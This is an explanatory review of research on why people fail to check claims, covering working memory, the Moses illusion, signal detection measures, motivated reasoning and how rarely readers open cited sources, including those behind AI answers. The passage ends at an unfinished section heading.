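# Limits of human fact-checking: working memory, attention and motivated reasoning

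## What checking a claim involves and how it is measured

Checking a claim, or verification, means comparing it with a source or other evidence to decide whether it is true or supported. Organisations such as Snopes and PolitiFact pay people to do this. Everyone else does it occasionally and usually in a hurry, as when a reader looks up a figure from a news story or a lawyer opens a judgment cited by a chatbot. Research on the subject has grown quickly. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, counted more than 4,000 scientific articles on false news since the US presidential election of 2016. Text-generating AI has added a practical reason to check claims. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, point to policies in law, research and healthcare that hold users responsible for errors in its output.

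### One claim and its source

In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, for example, participants saw tables of AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals, with false answers planted among the true ones, and marked each answer correct or incorrect. One false answer was about the capercaillie, a grouse that nests on the ground in Scottish pine forest. It stated that diversionary feeding (leaving out carrion so that predators have less reason to hunt for nests) had raised the bird's breeding success by 35% and cut predator sightings by 70%.

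The article's numbers are quite different. Lambin (2025), in *A surprisingly effective way to save the capercaillie*, reports that pine martens raided 53% of artificial nests without the feeding and 22% with it. In the fed areas, 85% of the hens recorded on camera had chicks, against 37% elsewhere, and there were 130% more chicks per hen. The article contains neither the 35% figure nor any count of predator sightings, and the researchers wanted to reduce the predators' effects without changing their numbers.

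Someone who meets the false claim in ordinary life has to do six things to check it. They have to notice that it might be wrong, though two plausible percentages give them little reason to doubt it. They then have to decide that it is worth looking into, search for a source that could settle the matter, compare the claim with it figure by figure, and weigh what they have found. Finally, they have to remember the result, or a month later they may recall the 70% as something they once read.

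Even this small case requires some weighing of evidence. In the same sentence as the 130% figure, Lambin writes that hens in fed areas had 1.9 chicks each and hens elsewhere had half that, which would be a rise of 100%. A press release, the University of St Andrews' *Capercaillie brood numbers soar with humane predator strategy* (2025), gives the unfed figure as 0.82, and going from 0.82 to 1.90 is a rise of about 130%. The 130% figure is therefore correct, since "half" was only an approximation. A strict checker might also object to the answer that the experimenters scored as correct, because it gives the fall in nest predation from 53% to 22% but omits that these were artificial nests with chicken eggs in them.

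Splitting a check into steps like this is useful because the remedy depends on which step failed. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026) traces the mistakes of automatic fact-checking systems. In one test, where the system searched only pre-selected relevant passages, the search step found all the necessary evidence for 226 of 228 claims. The system still returned "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer. For 33 of these, the judging step already had the complete evidence, so better searching would have helped very little.

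Working memory and the attention budget limit people at every step of checking a claim. Working memory is where a person holds and manipulates information during a task, and it has room for only a few items. Checking the capercaillie claim means keeping two percentages in mind while reading past half a dozen others. Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, and researchers often raise it by adding a second task. In *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* (Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues, 2026), students held a five-digit number in mind while judging headlines. The attention budget is the limited time and effort a person has for all the claims they meet. Respondents to a survey in *When Should I Trust This* (2026), a study of chatbot users, thought verification was important, but their willingness to put time and effort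 into it seemed to vary.

Beliefs and wishes can also bias a check. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice or accept evidence that fits an existing belief more readily than evidence against it. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. A gamekeeper might doubt the feeding results because he wants a cull of pine martens, or only because the results conflict with what he has believed for years. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, describe wishes and strong prior beliefs as competing explanations of the same pattern in people's answers.

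### Judging a headline and comparing a claim with a source

Most experiments in this field involve no source document. Participants see a headline, often laid out like a Facebook post, and rate how accurate they think it is. They judge by what they already know, the headline's tone, and the outlet's name if it is shown. Because the experimenter asks about accuracy, participants don't have to notice that a claim needs checking or decide to check it, and they never search for evidence or compare the claim with it.

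*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) includes both tasks. In the study, 1,128 Americans rated articles from the headline and the lede (the opening lines) alone, while three professional fact-checkers researched the same 207 articles in detail. Both groups produced "accuracy ratings", which are easy to confuse despite the difference in method. The professionals also disagreed with each other. All three chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, and their scores correlated at 0.62 on average, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Some of what looks like lay error in such studies is therefore uncertainty about the right answer.

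The effect of a source is easier to see when people check the same claims with and without it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) drew on a pool of 200 claims, half of them false, that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. Sixteen participants who saw only the claims got 59% right, where guessing would give 50%. Another sixteen, who also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked by a search program, got 73% right and spent about two and a half minutes on each claim. The paragraphs contained all the necessary information for only 81.5% of the claims, so some of the remaining errors were due to the search program. The groups were small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

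Irons and colleagues found 85.7% accuracy among the 54 people who had the whole article to consult. This figure isn't directly comparable with the two earlier ones, because the claims were different and many were simple, such as which country the study took place in. The researchers also excluded any article that a participant had never opened. They therefore measured how well people compare a claim with its source once they have been given the right document and have decided to look at it.

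Headline studies shed light on how checking begins, because they show which false claims look right to people, and those are presumably the claims people are least likely to look up. A general leaning towards belief or doubt may well also affect how people weigh a source. But one can infer very little from these studies about how well people compare a claim with a source. Someone who knows little about grouse may misjudge a headline about capercaillie and do perfectly well with the article open, while a birdwatcher who gets the headline right could still misread the article.

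### Sensitivity and response bias

Percentages of correct answers run together two things: how well a person tells true claims from false ones, and how ready that person is to say "true" in general. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception, separates them. Accepting a true claim counts as a hit, and accepting a false one as a false alarm. Write H for the share of true claims that a person accepts and FA for the share of false claims. Then sensitivity, d′ (read "d-prime"), and response bias, c, are

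d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] / 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The formulas assume that every claim strikes a person as more or less plausible, and that the person answers "true" whenever plausibility passes some cut-off. True claims seem more plausible than false ones on average, but plausibility varies within each group, so the two bell curves overlap. The distance between the two averages is d′, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing. A negative c means a lean towards "true" and a positive c a lean towards "false".

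Suppose Ann accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, while Bob accepts 60% and 20%. For Ann, z(H) is 0.84 and z(FA) is −0.25, so her d′ is about 1.1 and her c is about −0.29. For Bob, the values are 0.25 and −0.84, so his d′ is the same and his c is +0.29.

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 80% | 60% |
| False claims accepted | 40% | 20% |
| d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| c | −0.29 | +0.29 |
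| Wrong verdicts per 100 claims, 50 of them false | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong verdicts per 100 claims, 5 of them false | 21 | 39 |

The last two rows show why c deserves as much attention as d′. With equal numbers of true and false claims, Ann and Bob make equally many mistakes. When nearly all the claims are true, Bob makes almost twice as many mistakes as Ann because he rejects more true claims. But he lets through one false claim where Ann lets through two, which might justify the extra rejections if the claims were about drug doses.

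Sensitivity (the ability to tell true headlines from false ones) can change while response bias (the readiness to answer "true") stays the same. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, participants judged 72.7% of headlines correctly without time pressure and 69.6% with it. Their estimated sensitivity fell from 1.44 to 1.17, but their response bias did not change.

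The same calculation makes the 85.7% accuracy that Irons and colleagues report less impressive. About 30% of the answers in that experiment were false, and participants with the full article accepted 71.5% of all answers. Together, these figures imply that they accepted roughly 91% of the true answers and, even with the source in front of them, 26% of the false ones, which gives a d′ of about 2 and a c of about −0.35.

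The measures have weaknesses. z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so analysts have to adjust those rates. Puebla and colleagues replaced a rate of 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of headlines, and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N). The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have the same width, which analysts cannot test with plain true-or-false answers. A short list of headlines also measures individuals imprecisely. When Puebla and colleagues scored each student separately on the odd-numbered and even-numbered items of a 32-headline test, the two halves correlated at only 0.40 for d′ and 0.21 for c. Averages over hundreds of people are still useful despite this noise, but one person's c from such a test means little.

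Many studies use a simpler measure, discernment, which is the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. Ann and Bob both score 40 percentage points. Someone who accepted 95% of true claims and 55% of false ones would also score 40, although their d′ would be 1.5. The two measures can rank people differently near the ends of the scale.

### What the pooled headline studies found

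Pfänder and Altay combined 303 effects from 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. For most of these studies they had only average ratings, not individual answers, so they could not calculate d′ or c. They instead used discernment and a second measure they call skepticism bias, which is the error on true news (how far ratings fall below the maximum) minus the error on false news (how far ratings are above the minimum). In their example, people who accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news make errors of 50 and 20 points, for a skepticism bias of +30. People who accept 80% of true news and 50% of false news have the same discernment but a skepticism bias of −30.

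Both results are expressed as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that different rating scales can be compared. Cohen's d is related to d′, but the two numbers are not interchangeable. Discernment was large (d = 1.12) and skepticism bias was small (d = 0.32). When asked, people can tell true headlines from false ones, and they err slightly more by doubting true news than by believing false news.

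The discernment result looks reliable. Discernment was positive in 298 of the 303 estimates, and 80% of the roughly 42,000 people whose individual answers were available rated true news above false news on average. The other 20% rated false news as high as true news or higher, though a few of them probably did so by chance, since a typical list had only 18 headlines.

The skepticism is much less consistent. It was positive in 203 of 303 estimates, and its size depended on the answer format. It was 0.51 on four-point scales, about 0.2 with a plain yes or no, and close to zero on seven-point scales. In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 256,337 individual judgements from 31 American experiments and found no overall lean toward believing or disbelieving headlines, though individual studies leaned both ways. Participants got 68.5% of the true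 headlines right and 67.2% of the false ones.

### Who picked the headlines

A d′ depends on both the people tested and the items they judge. The pooled percentages from Sultan and colleagues correspond to a d′ of a little over 0.9, whereas the Chilean students whom Puebla and colleagues tested on COVID-19 headlines reached 2.8. Some of that gap may reflect a well-educated sample, but Puebla and colleagues suspect that the task was too easy. Allen and colleagues illustrate the effect of item difficulty with two pairs of statements. Anyone can say whether the earth is round or a cube, but few know whether the Pacific is 34,000 or 36,000 feet deep at its deepest point.

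In the great majority of the studies that Pfänder and Altay pooled, the false headlines came from fact-checking websites. There are several reasons to think that these studies overstate how well people tell true news from false. Careful readers can often see through a headline that a fact-checker rated simply "false", but *More than true or false* notes that misinformation is often partly true or hard to discredit. Participants may already have seen the fact-check. Being asked about accuracy also makes them attend to it, which they may not do while scrolling. Three papers in the meta-analysis avoided hand-picking by collecting headlines automatically as outlets published them, and had them rated soon afterwards. Discernment in these studies was below the meta-analysis's average, and participants leaned towards believing too much. These papers are the closest thing to a direct test and suggest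 that the other studies do overstate discernment, but they can't settle the matter because all three were American, with 10,170 participants between them.

Other features of the design also put participants at a disadvantage. Outside the laboratory, people can look things up. They can also avoid outlets they distrust, which a test with assigned headlines does not measure. Some studies hide the outlet's name. Sultan and colleagues found that participants were better at telling true headlines from false ones when the name was visible, though Pfänder and Altay found no reliable difference. Nearly all the experiments that Sultan and colleagues analysed used equal numbers of true and false headlines, a mix very unlike that of real news. In *Truth and Bias, Left and Right*, Clemm von Hohenberg (2023) checked 40 political items drawn at random from a large Google News collection, and all of them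 were true. Google favours established outlets, so this result overstates the accuracy of the news people see, but when most news is true, a habit of believing it does far less harm than a test with equal numbers of true and false headlines suggests.

The choice of items can even determine which group looks better. Clemm von Hohenberg reanalysed an earlier experiment with 24 headlines, in which Clinton supporters had told true from false better than Trump supporters. He drew 16 of the 24 headlines at random 500 times, always keeping the balance between true and false and between the parties. The Clinton supporters' advantage was statistically significant in only 49.2% of the draws, although the participants and their answers were the same in each.

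## Noticing an error while reading

Readers are rarely asked whether a text is accurate, except in experiments on headlines, so their first doubt usually has to arise as they read. Sometimes it does, because people automatically compare what they read with what they know and believe, even when they don't intend to check it. Psychologists call this validation.

Much of the evidence comes from reading times. In one story that researchers have used repeatedly, two elderly men, Henry and Arthur, stop in a park to watch some men playing chess in one version and cards in the other. After a passage about other things, both versions say that Arthur wants to go back to the chess game. With stories like this, readers of the contradictory version typically take longer to read that sentence and the next one. *Validation of illustrated texts* (Frick and Schüler, 2026) traces the finding through three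 decades of experiments.

### How the RI-Val model works

The resonance-integration-validation model, or RI-Val, is a detailed account of validation that the psychologists O'Brien and Cook published in 2016. In the first stage, activation, each phrase calls up related material from earlier in the text and from general knowledge, without deliberate searching, if the overlap is strong enough. For example, if a story has described men playing chess at a table in a park, the words "the chess game" make the park, the men and their game available again, some sooner than others.

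Once at least two ideas are active in working memory, integration links them according to how much they have in common, so the chess game is linked to the game in the park. Validation then checks the new link against the other active material by comparing their features. The reader accepts the link if enough features match, but has trouble understanding and slows down if they conflict.

The three processes start in this order but then overlap, and each runs to its end even after the reader has moved on. Readers move on when the text seems coherent enough, a point that O'Brien and Cook call the coherence threshold. As a result, readers often slow down on the sentence after the contradiction.

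Readers overlook near misses partly because feature matching can detect that features agree without establishing how they fit together. In the sentence "Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark", the match is nearly complete because Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures to whom God gives instructions, and everything else belongs to the ark story. Only a reader who works out who did what will find the error. Readers also validate a sentence only against information that is active in memory at that moment, so they won't detect a conflict if the name Noah has not come to mind by the time the match seems good enough.

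Readers who stumble over an error usually don't go back to find out why. *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?* reports eye-tracking data on texts that used the wrong word to refer to something mentioned earlier. The mistake disrupted reading, but most backward eye movements stayed within the same line, and few reached the passage with the right word. Readers resolved the difficulty from memory instead.

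RI-Val does not explain everything. Readers usually have more difficulty with implausible information, but in *Expecting the unexpected* this effect shrank or reversed when the scenario was a dream. Feature matching alone does not predict this, because an implausible event matches a reader's knowledge no better in a dream than in any other scenario. Readers' expectations about the kind of text evidently matter too.

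### Automatic rejection of false statements

A longer reading time might only mean that a sentence was hard to understand. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, tested more directly whether readers reject false statements. They adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word and slow down when the word names a different colour. In their version, the epistemic Stroop task, a simple true or false statement appears one word at a time and the participant has to say whether the last word is spelled correctly. The truth of the statement is irrelevant to the task, but participants took longer to answer "yes" when the word completed a false statement, presumably because they had already begun to respond "no" to the statement itself. In a further experiment, true statements interfered with "no" answers. Participants also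 continued to validate statements under extra cognitive load.

Richter and colleagues expect readers to reject false information quickly only when they have accessible, certain and relevant knowledge. They note that the classic evidence for the opposite view, that people at first accept whatever they read, came from invented facts that nobody could know anything about.

The delays are also very short. In *More than true or false*, 84 German speakers read claims on disputed topics, such as biofuels and vegan diets for children, and judged whether the last word was blue. They took an average of 523 milliseconds to answer "yes" after a false claim and 473 after a true one. That 50-millisecond difference is enough to show that readers validated the claims, but they are unlikely to feel it as doubt.

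### When a false claim fits the reader's beliefs

Participants in that experiment had first stated their side on each topic, so the researchers could separate claims that fit their views from claims that opposed them. Among opposing claims, false ones delayed the "yes" by about 63 milliseconds compared with true ones. The delay was only about 8 milliseconds among claims that fit their views, which was not statistically significant. A second experiment with 226 people found delays of about 74 and 25 milliseconds, and again only the larger was statistically significant. Automatic rejection seems to weaken when a falsehood fits what the reader already believes.

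This evidence is fairly weak. In both experiments, the contrast between congenial and uncongenial claims only just reached significance on a one-tailed test. In the smaller experiment, false claims also slowed the "no" answers, which an automatic tendency to say "no" cannot explain. Some of that slowing may have come from general disruption.

The results are much clearer for open judgements. The 226 participants also judged 40 of these claims true or false, with these results (d′ and c follow from the percentages by the formulas given earlier):

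| | Congenial | Neutral | Uncongenial |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 80% | 69% | 62% |
| False claims accepted | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| d′ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| c | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Beliefs changed people's sensitivity to the difference between true and false very little. They mainly moved the cut-off for acceptance, so that people accepted more of everything on their own side, true or false. Participants took longer when they answered correctly against their beliefs.

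Lack of knowledge explains only some of the wrong judgements. Before judging the claims, participants answered a multiple-choice question on the fact behind each one. For example, the question on what children need calcium for went with the claim that a vegan diet is healthy for children because the calcium in animal products harms them. Participants got 30 of the 40 right on average, though each question had three options, so some correct answers were guesses. Knowing the relevant fact cut the odds of a wrong judgement by only about a quarter.

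### The Moses illusion

The best-known demonstration that people overlook errors they could correct uses an uncontroversial topic. In 1981 Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Most people answer "two", although it was Noah who took the animals in the story. Erickson and Mattson had warned participants that some questions might contain a distortion that made them unanswerable. Even so, across four such questions, participants who knew the correct name answered as if the question were undistorted 52.3% of the time.

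In a second experiment, participants judged whether a statement with the wrong name at the front ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") was true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5%. Both the position of the name and the type of question had changed, so the figures don't show which change helped. A third experiment varied the name. As feature matching predicts, more people missed the error when the wrong name was closer in meaning to the correct one, and the illusion disappeared with "Nixon".

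People often answer a question that contains a wrong name or term even when they can mark it as unanswerable. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, included that option with every question to test whether people notice the error and politely answer the question the experimenter must have meant. More than 900 participants across four experiments answered 40 trivia questions, half of them with a wrong name or term. German students still fell for 49% of the distorted questions and an American online sample for 53%.

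Two of the experiments tested whether people fell for distorted questions because they weren't trying. Students gained or lost 0, 15 or 30 cents per answer, so a perfect score at the highest rate was worth €12. In the combined results, students without incentives fell for 8.9 of the 20 distorted questions, and those playing for 30 cents fell for 7.8. Most of that small improvement came from the 30-cent group choosing "don't know" more often. They correctly identified only slightly more distorted questions (9.1 against 8.8), and their total of correct answers did not improve. The results give little reason to think that motivation alone would remove the illusion, although a lawyer whose career depends on a citation has more at stake than €12.

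### Missing an error despite knowing the answer

Knowledge neglect is the failure to use knowledge that one has. To measure it, Speckmann and Unkelbach followed the trivia questions with open questions such as "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?", which the American participants answered correctly 73% of the time. When the researchers counted only the trivia questions for which a participant had shown the relevant knowledge, the error rate dropped from 54% to 52%, so ignorance accounted for almost none of the illusion.

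In terms of RI-Val, the fact is in memory, but either it does not become active in time or the rest of the match outweighs it. Speckmann and Unkelbach favour the second explanation, that the matching parts of the question are enough to pass the threshold for an answer even when someone is making an effort. However, earlier studies they review found fewer errors among experts and when the text was harder to process.

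Knowledge neglect can also cause lasting errors. *More than true or false* describes an experiment by Fazio and colleagues in which people answered simple questions, such as which ocean is the largest, and two weeks later read stories containing plausible mistakes about the same facts. Some then gave the story's wrong answer to questions they had previously got right.

### Contradictions within a text

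Checking a text often involves comparing one passage with another, and general knowledge may not help. For example, a reader can't use it to work out which game was being played in the park in a story. In 2023, Singer and colleagues asked people to judge whether each sentence of such stories was consistent with everything before it. Participants missed nearly half of the contradictions, even though they had been told to look for them.

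Frick and Schüler repeated this with 180 people and 20 stories, and illustrated some of the stories, hoping that a drawing of the card players would make the later mention of chess stand out. The pictures didn't help, as participants missed 44% of the contradictions without them and 42% with them. Participants wrongly objected to only about 4% of the corresponding sentences in consistent stories. That gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about −0.8, a strong lean towards "consistent". Frick and Schüler suggest that the task encouraged this lean because nearly every sentence was consistent, which is also true of most ordinary reading.

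In two further experiments, with 276 and 233 participants, some people read a text that mentioned only "a game", and only the picture showed cards. They flagged the chess sentence 42% of the time in the first experiment and 56% in the second, where the instructions included an example of a picture contradicting a sentence. When the text mentioned cards, the rates were between 61% and 68%. The true gap is probably wider, because people also flagged the chess sentence about a quarter of the time when there was no picture and nothing contradicted it.

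Forgetting was not the main cause of the misses. After all 20 stories in the first experiment, Frick and Schüler asked about the key detail in each one, such as which game the men had been playing. For contradictory stories without pictures, participants chose the original version 66% of the time and the later, conflicting one 19% of the time. Only 12% of answers were "both", so few people had reconciled the two versions by assuming that the men played chess as well as cards.

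It is unclear whether readers who miss a contradiction still register it at some level. The stories that Singer and colleagues used had slowed readers down in a separate experiment, which suggests that people detect more than they report. But that slowdown is an average, and it could come entirely from the times when readers did notice. Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, found this pattern with grammatical errors. They tracked readers' eyes over sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication" and then asked whether anything had been wrong. Readers usually said no, and when they did, their eyes had slowed only very slightly, by no more than the verb's unexpectedness would explain.

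Factual errors may work differently. Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, cite a study by Williams and colleagues in which Moses-type errors disrupted reading even when people failed to detect them. The dispute matters less for fact-checking than it might seem, because a reader who is unaware of the disruption has no reason to look anything up.

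### How the source affects what readers notice

Readers could compensate for gaps in their knowledge by considering who is speaking. Wertgen and Richter wrote short stories in which a character with high or low expertise makes a true or false claim. In one story, Sandra takes her children to a planetarium. Depending on the version, she knows a lot about astronomy or almost nothing, and she tells them that the biggest planet in the solar system is Jupiter or the sun.

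Students rated the plausibility of these statements from 1 to 7. False statements scored 2.7 from a novice and 2.4 from an expert, while true ones scored 5.0 from a novice and 5.7 from an expert. In a second experiment, 59 people simply read the stories. They took 3.86 seconds to read a false statement from an expert and 3.67 seconds to read one from a novice, and the difference persisted into the next sentence. Expertise made no reliable difference to reading time for true statements. An obvious falsehood is thus more jarring from someone who ought to know better. In a separate set of ratings, making a false statement lowered a character's credibility by about 2.1 points, while being described as a novice lowered it by about 1.4.

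An earlier study by Foy and colleagues got a conflicting result. In their story, a party guest who is either sober or on drugs announces that there are wolves in the yard, and readers took in the news faster when the guest was sober. Wertgen and Richter attribute the conflict to the type of claim. Their own readers could tell that the sun is not a planet, but Foy's readers had no way to know what was in the yard. On this view, a credible source makes a claim easier to accept if the reader can't judge it, but harder to accept if it is blatantly false. This remains a hypothesis, since the experiments also differed in what made a speaker credible (expertise in one, trustworthiness in the other). A proper test would vary plausibility by degrees within a single experiment. If the hypothesis is right, a respected outlet's name makes readers less careful mainly about unfamiliar claims, which they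 are least able to check against what they already know.

### Which errors readers catch unaided

Readers are most reliable at catching gross errors on familiar subjects, and Nixon on the ark is the clearest tested case. They catch plausible substitutions much less often. In direct tests, people missed about half of the wrong names in the trivia questions and around 40% of the contradictions in the stories. The participants knew that errors might be present, so the miss rate in casual reading is probably higher.

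None of these experiments isolated a change to a figure, so the prediction for a shifted number is an inference. A reader would notice a report that pine martens had raided an impossible 130% of the nests. But hardly anyone remembers the true figure, so few would notice that the 35% in the false capercaillie claim is wrong. Someone who had read the article earlier would be more likely to notice, though perhaps only slightly. *More than true or false* cites work by van Moort and colleagues in which conflicts with an earlier passage disturbed readers less than conflicts with known history did.

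A dropped qualifier is probably even harder to notice. The answer about nest predation that omitted the word "artificial" contains nothing false for validation to catch, because every remaining word matches the source. The evidence here is also indirect. In earlier eye-tracking experiments, Staub and colleagues found that readers very often overlook a missing word even when its absence makes the sentence ungrammatical, and omitting "artificial" leaves the sentence grammatical. A person who looks up only the claims that feel wrong is therefore unlikely to notice a changed number or a missing qualifier.

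## Deciding whether a claim is worth checking

A reader who doubts a claim still has to decide whether to look it up, and a reader with no doubts may look it up anyway because a mistake would have serious consequences. Every check uses some of the reader's limited attention, so it makes sense to compare the effort a check takes with the harm it is likely to prevent.

### The price of a check

A check is worth making when

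p × h × L > t × v

where p is the chance that the claim is wrong, h is the chance that the check will reveal the error if there is one, and L is the loss the reader avoids by finding it. The time the check takes is t, and v is the value of that time. Multiplying p, h and L gives the average saving from a check, and t × v gives its price.

With the article supplied, participants in the experiment by Irons and colleagues took about 46 seconds per correct judgement, which at $30 an hour comes to about $0.38. Suppose that acting on a false claim would cost the reader $20. Whether the check pays then depends on p and h:

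| | Check pays | Check does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error (p) | 5% | 2% |
| Chance the check finds it (h) | 70% | 40% |
| Loss avoided (L) | $20 | $20 |
| Average saving | $0.70 | $0.16 |
| Price | $0.38 | $0.38 |

An h of 70% is realistic for someone who has the right document, since participants in that experiment rejected about 74% of the false answers. But h could easily drop to 40% if the source is long and technical. Finding the source also takes time. If the whole check then takes five minutes, its cost rises to $2.50, and the check in the first column is worth doing only if a mistake would cost more than about $71.

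Fully checking an AI answer that contains 20 such claims would take just over 15 minutes and cost $7.67. With the figures in the first column, the average saving would be $14, so even the full check would be worth it. But few people have 15 minutes to check every answer they read. Someone with three minutes can check about four claims, and does best by choosing those with the largest saving per second of checking, such as a drug dose rather than the year the drug went on sale.

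The rule leaves out the chance that a check will lead the reader to reject a true claim. In the same experiment, participants with the article open also rejected about 9% of the true answers. If f is the chance of rejecting a true claim and M is what that mistake costs the reader, each check costs a further (1 − p) × f × M on average. With f at 9%, an M of only $3.70 cancels the entire gain in the first column. The risk outside the experiment is probably lower, because 30% of the experiment's answers were false, and people who expect only 5% to be false should be slower to reject a claim.

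Whether a claim is worth checking also depends on who is harmed if it is false. Someone who shares a false claim with 500 followers may suffer no harm, so a check that would be well worth making for the followers' sake can still be a waste of time for the person sharing.

### How rarely people open the source

Wikipedia readers rarely open the sources an article cites, even though these are often one click away. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged how readers of the English edition used references over four weeks in spring 2019, leaving out editors and bots. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views, with a rate of 0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. The articles cited 24 million different web addresses, and nobody clicked on 93% of them during the month. Desktop readers more often held the cursor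 over a footnote number, which displays the reference but doesn't show whether the source supports the statement.

The AI summaries at the top of many Google results also link to their sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults, which included nearly 69,000 different Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. When a page had a summary, users clicked on a link inside it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. When a page had no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

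The summaries may not cause all of that difference, because they appear more often for long searches and questions, and people may click less after such searches anyway. Pew Research Center also had to reconstruct the results pages by rerunning the searches in April, so some users may have seen a different summary or none.

These click rates don't measure how many worthwhile checks people skip, since most visits to Wikipedia or Google involve nothing worth 46 seconds of checking. A better test gives people a reason to check. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates questioned nine AI chat systems and evaluated the accuracy of the answers. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% for every system and were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12% respectively, while satisfaction with most systems averaged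 more than 4 out of 5. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, and nothing depended on their verdicts, but they clicked surprisingly little for people asked to judge accuracy.

Reading rates on social media are also low. In *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), Sundar, Snyder and colleagues analysed over 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. They found that users had forwarded about 75% of the links without clicking on them, an often repeated figure. Users did so more often with politically extreme content and with content that matched their own politics.

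That figure is a share of forwarded links, so it doesn't mean that three out of four people share news unread. A minority of prolific users could account for much of it. According to NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, an article from Snyder's university, the team analysed only links with more than 2,395 shares. Snyder concedes in the article that some users may have studied a post by other means before sharing it. Someone who had already read the story on the newspaper's site, for example, would have had no need to click. Many of those who did click probably read the story without checking anything.

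### What people say they do

In surveys, people say they are fairly willing to click. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports on a representative British study by the polling firm Ipsos for the AOP, a publishers' association with an obvious interest in the subject. Of ChatGPT users, 26% said they would click on at least one media link in a response. For a Google search with an AI summary, the figure was 34%. Both figures are far higher than Pew's 1%, but the gap doesn't measure how much people exaggerate, because Ipsos asked British users about their intentions and Pew counted actual visits by Americans.

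Comparing what the same people say and do is more informative. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, each shown with a chatbot's answer. About half of the answers each participant saw were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button for a web search or go anywhere else online, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

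Afterwards, 115 of the 199 people said they had checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. In the logs, however, only 54 people visited ordinary, non-AI websites for some questions and not others, while 82 did so for all six and 63 for none. A few of the 115 may have varied their use of other AI tools instead, but most people seem to have had a fixed habit.

### Who checks a chatbot's answers

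The statistical analysis by Yazan and colleagues also suggests a role for habit. Participants differed greatly in how likely they were to visit an ordinary website, but neither the choice of question nor whether the chatbot was right made a measurable difference. Participants were somewhat more likely to look elsewhere when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot. Each standard deviation increase in perceived difficulty multiplied the odds by about 1.5.

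Trust in chatbots was much more strongly associated with whether people visited an ordinary website. The odds of a visit were about 15 times lower for each additional standard deviation of trust. The researchers treat trust as an attitude people brought with them, but participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the six questions. People who had checked were more likely to find out that half the answers were wrong, so checking may have caused some of their distrust.

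Hardly anyone should have checked under the cost rule, because the bonus was £0.10 per question and 46 seconds were worth £0.16 at the study's pay rate of £12.50 an hour. The 82 people who looked every time presumably did so out of habit, curiosity or a wish to do the task properly.

People who visited more ordinary websites were no more accurate. The researchers had looked for questions with conflicting sources, so h was probably lower here than in most everyday checks. For example, one question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers' answer is 2009, for France, but some sources give 2000, for Estonia. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall, but individuals did no better on the questions where they consulted more of them. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who uses several tools.

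People also skip checks that would take less than a minute. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people answered questions about news videos, some under a minute long and others up to five minutes. Without an AI assistant, participants watched the relevant part of the video for 75.2% of their answers. With one, they used only the assistant for 41.9% of answers and only the relevant part of the video for 25.5%. Use of the assistant alone rose by 15 to 17 percentage points between the first round and the third.

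In the third round, the assistant began giving some participants plausible false answers without warning. Their accuracy fell to about 20% on questions for which they hadn't watched the relevant part of the video. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a system's wrong output. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5, so participants had little sense that anything had changed. A few may have been suspicious. With short videos, participants asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of answers when it was giving false information and 7.9% when it wasn't.

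### Judging in a hurry

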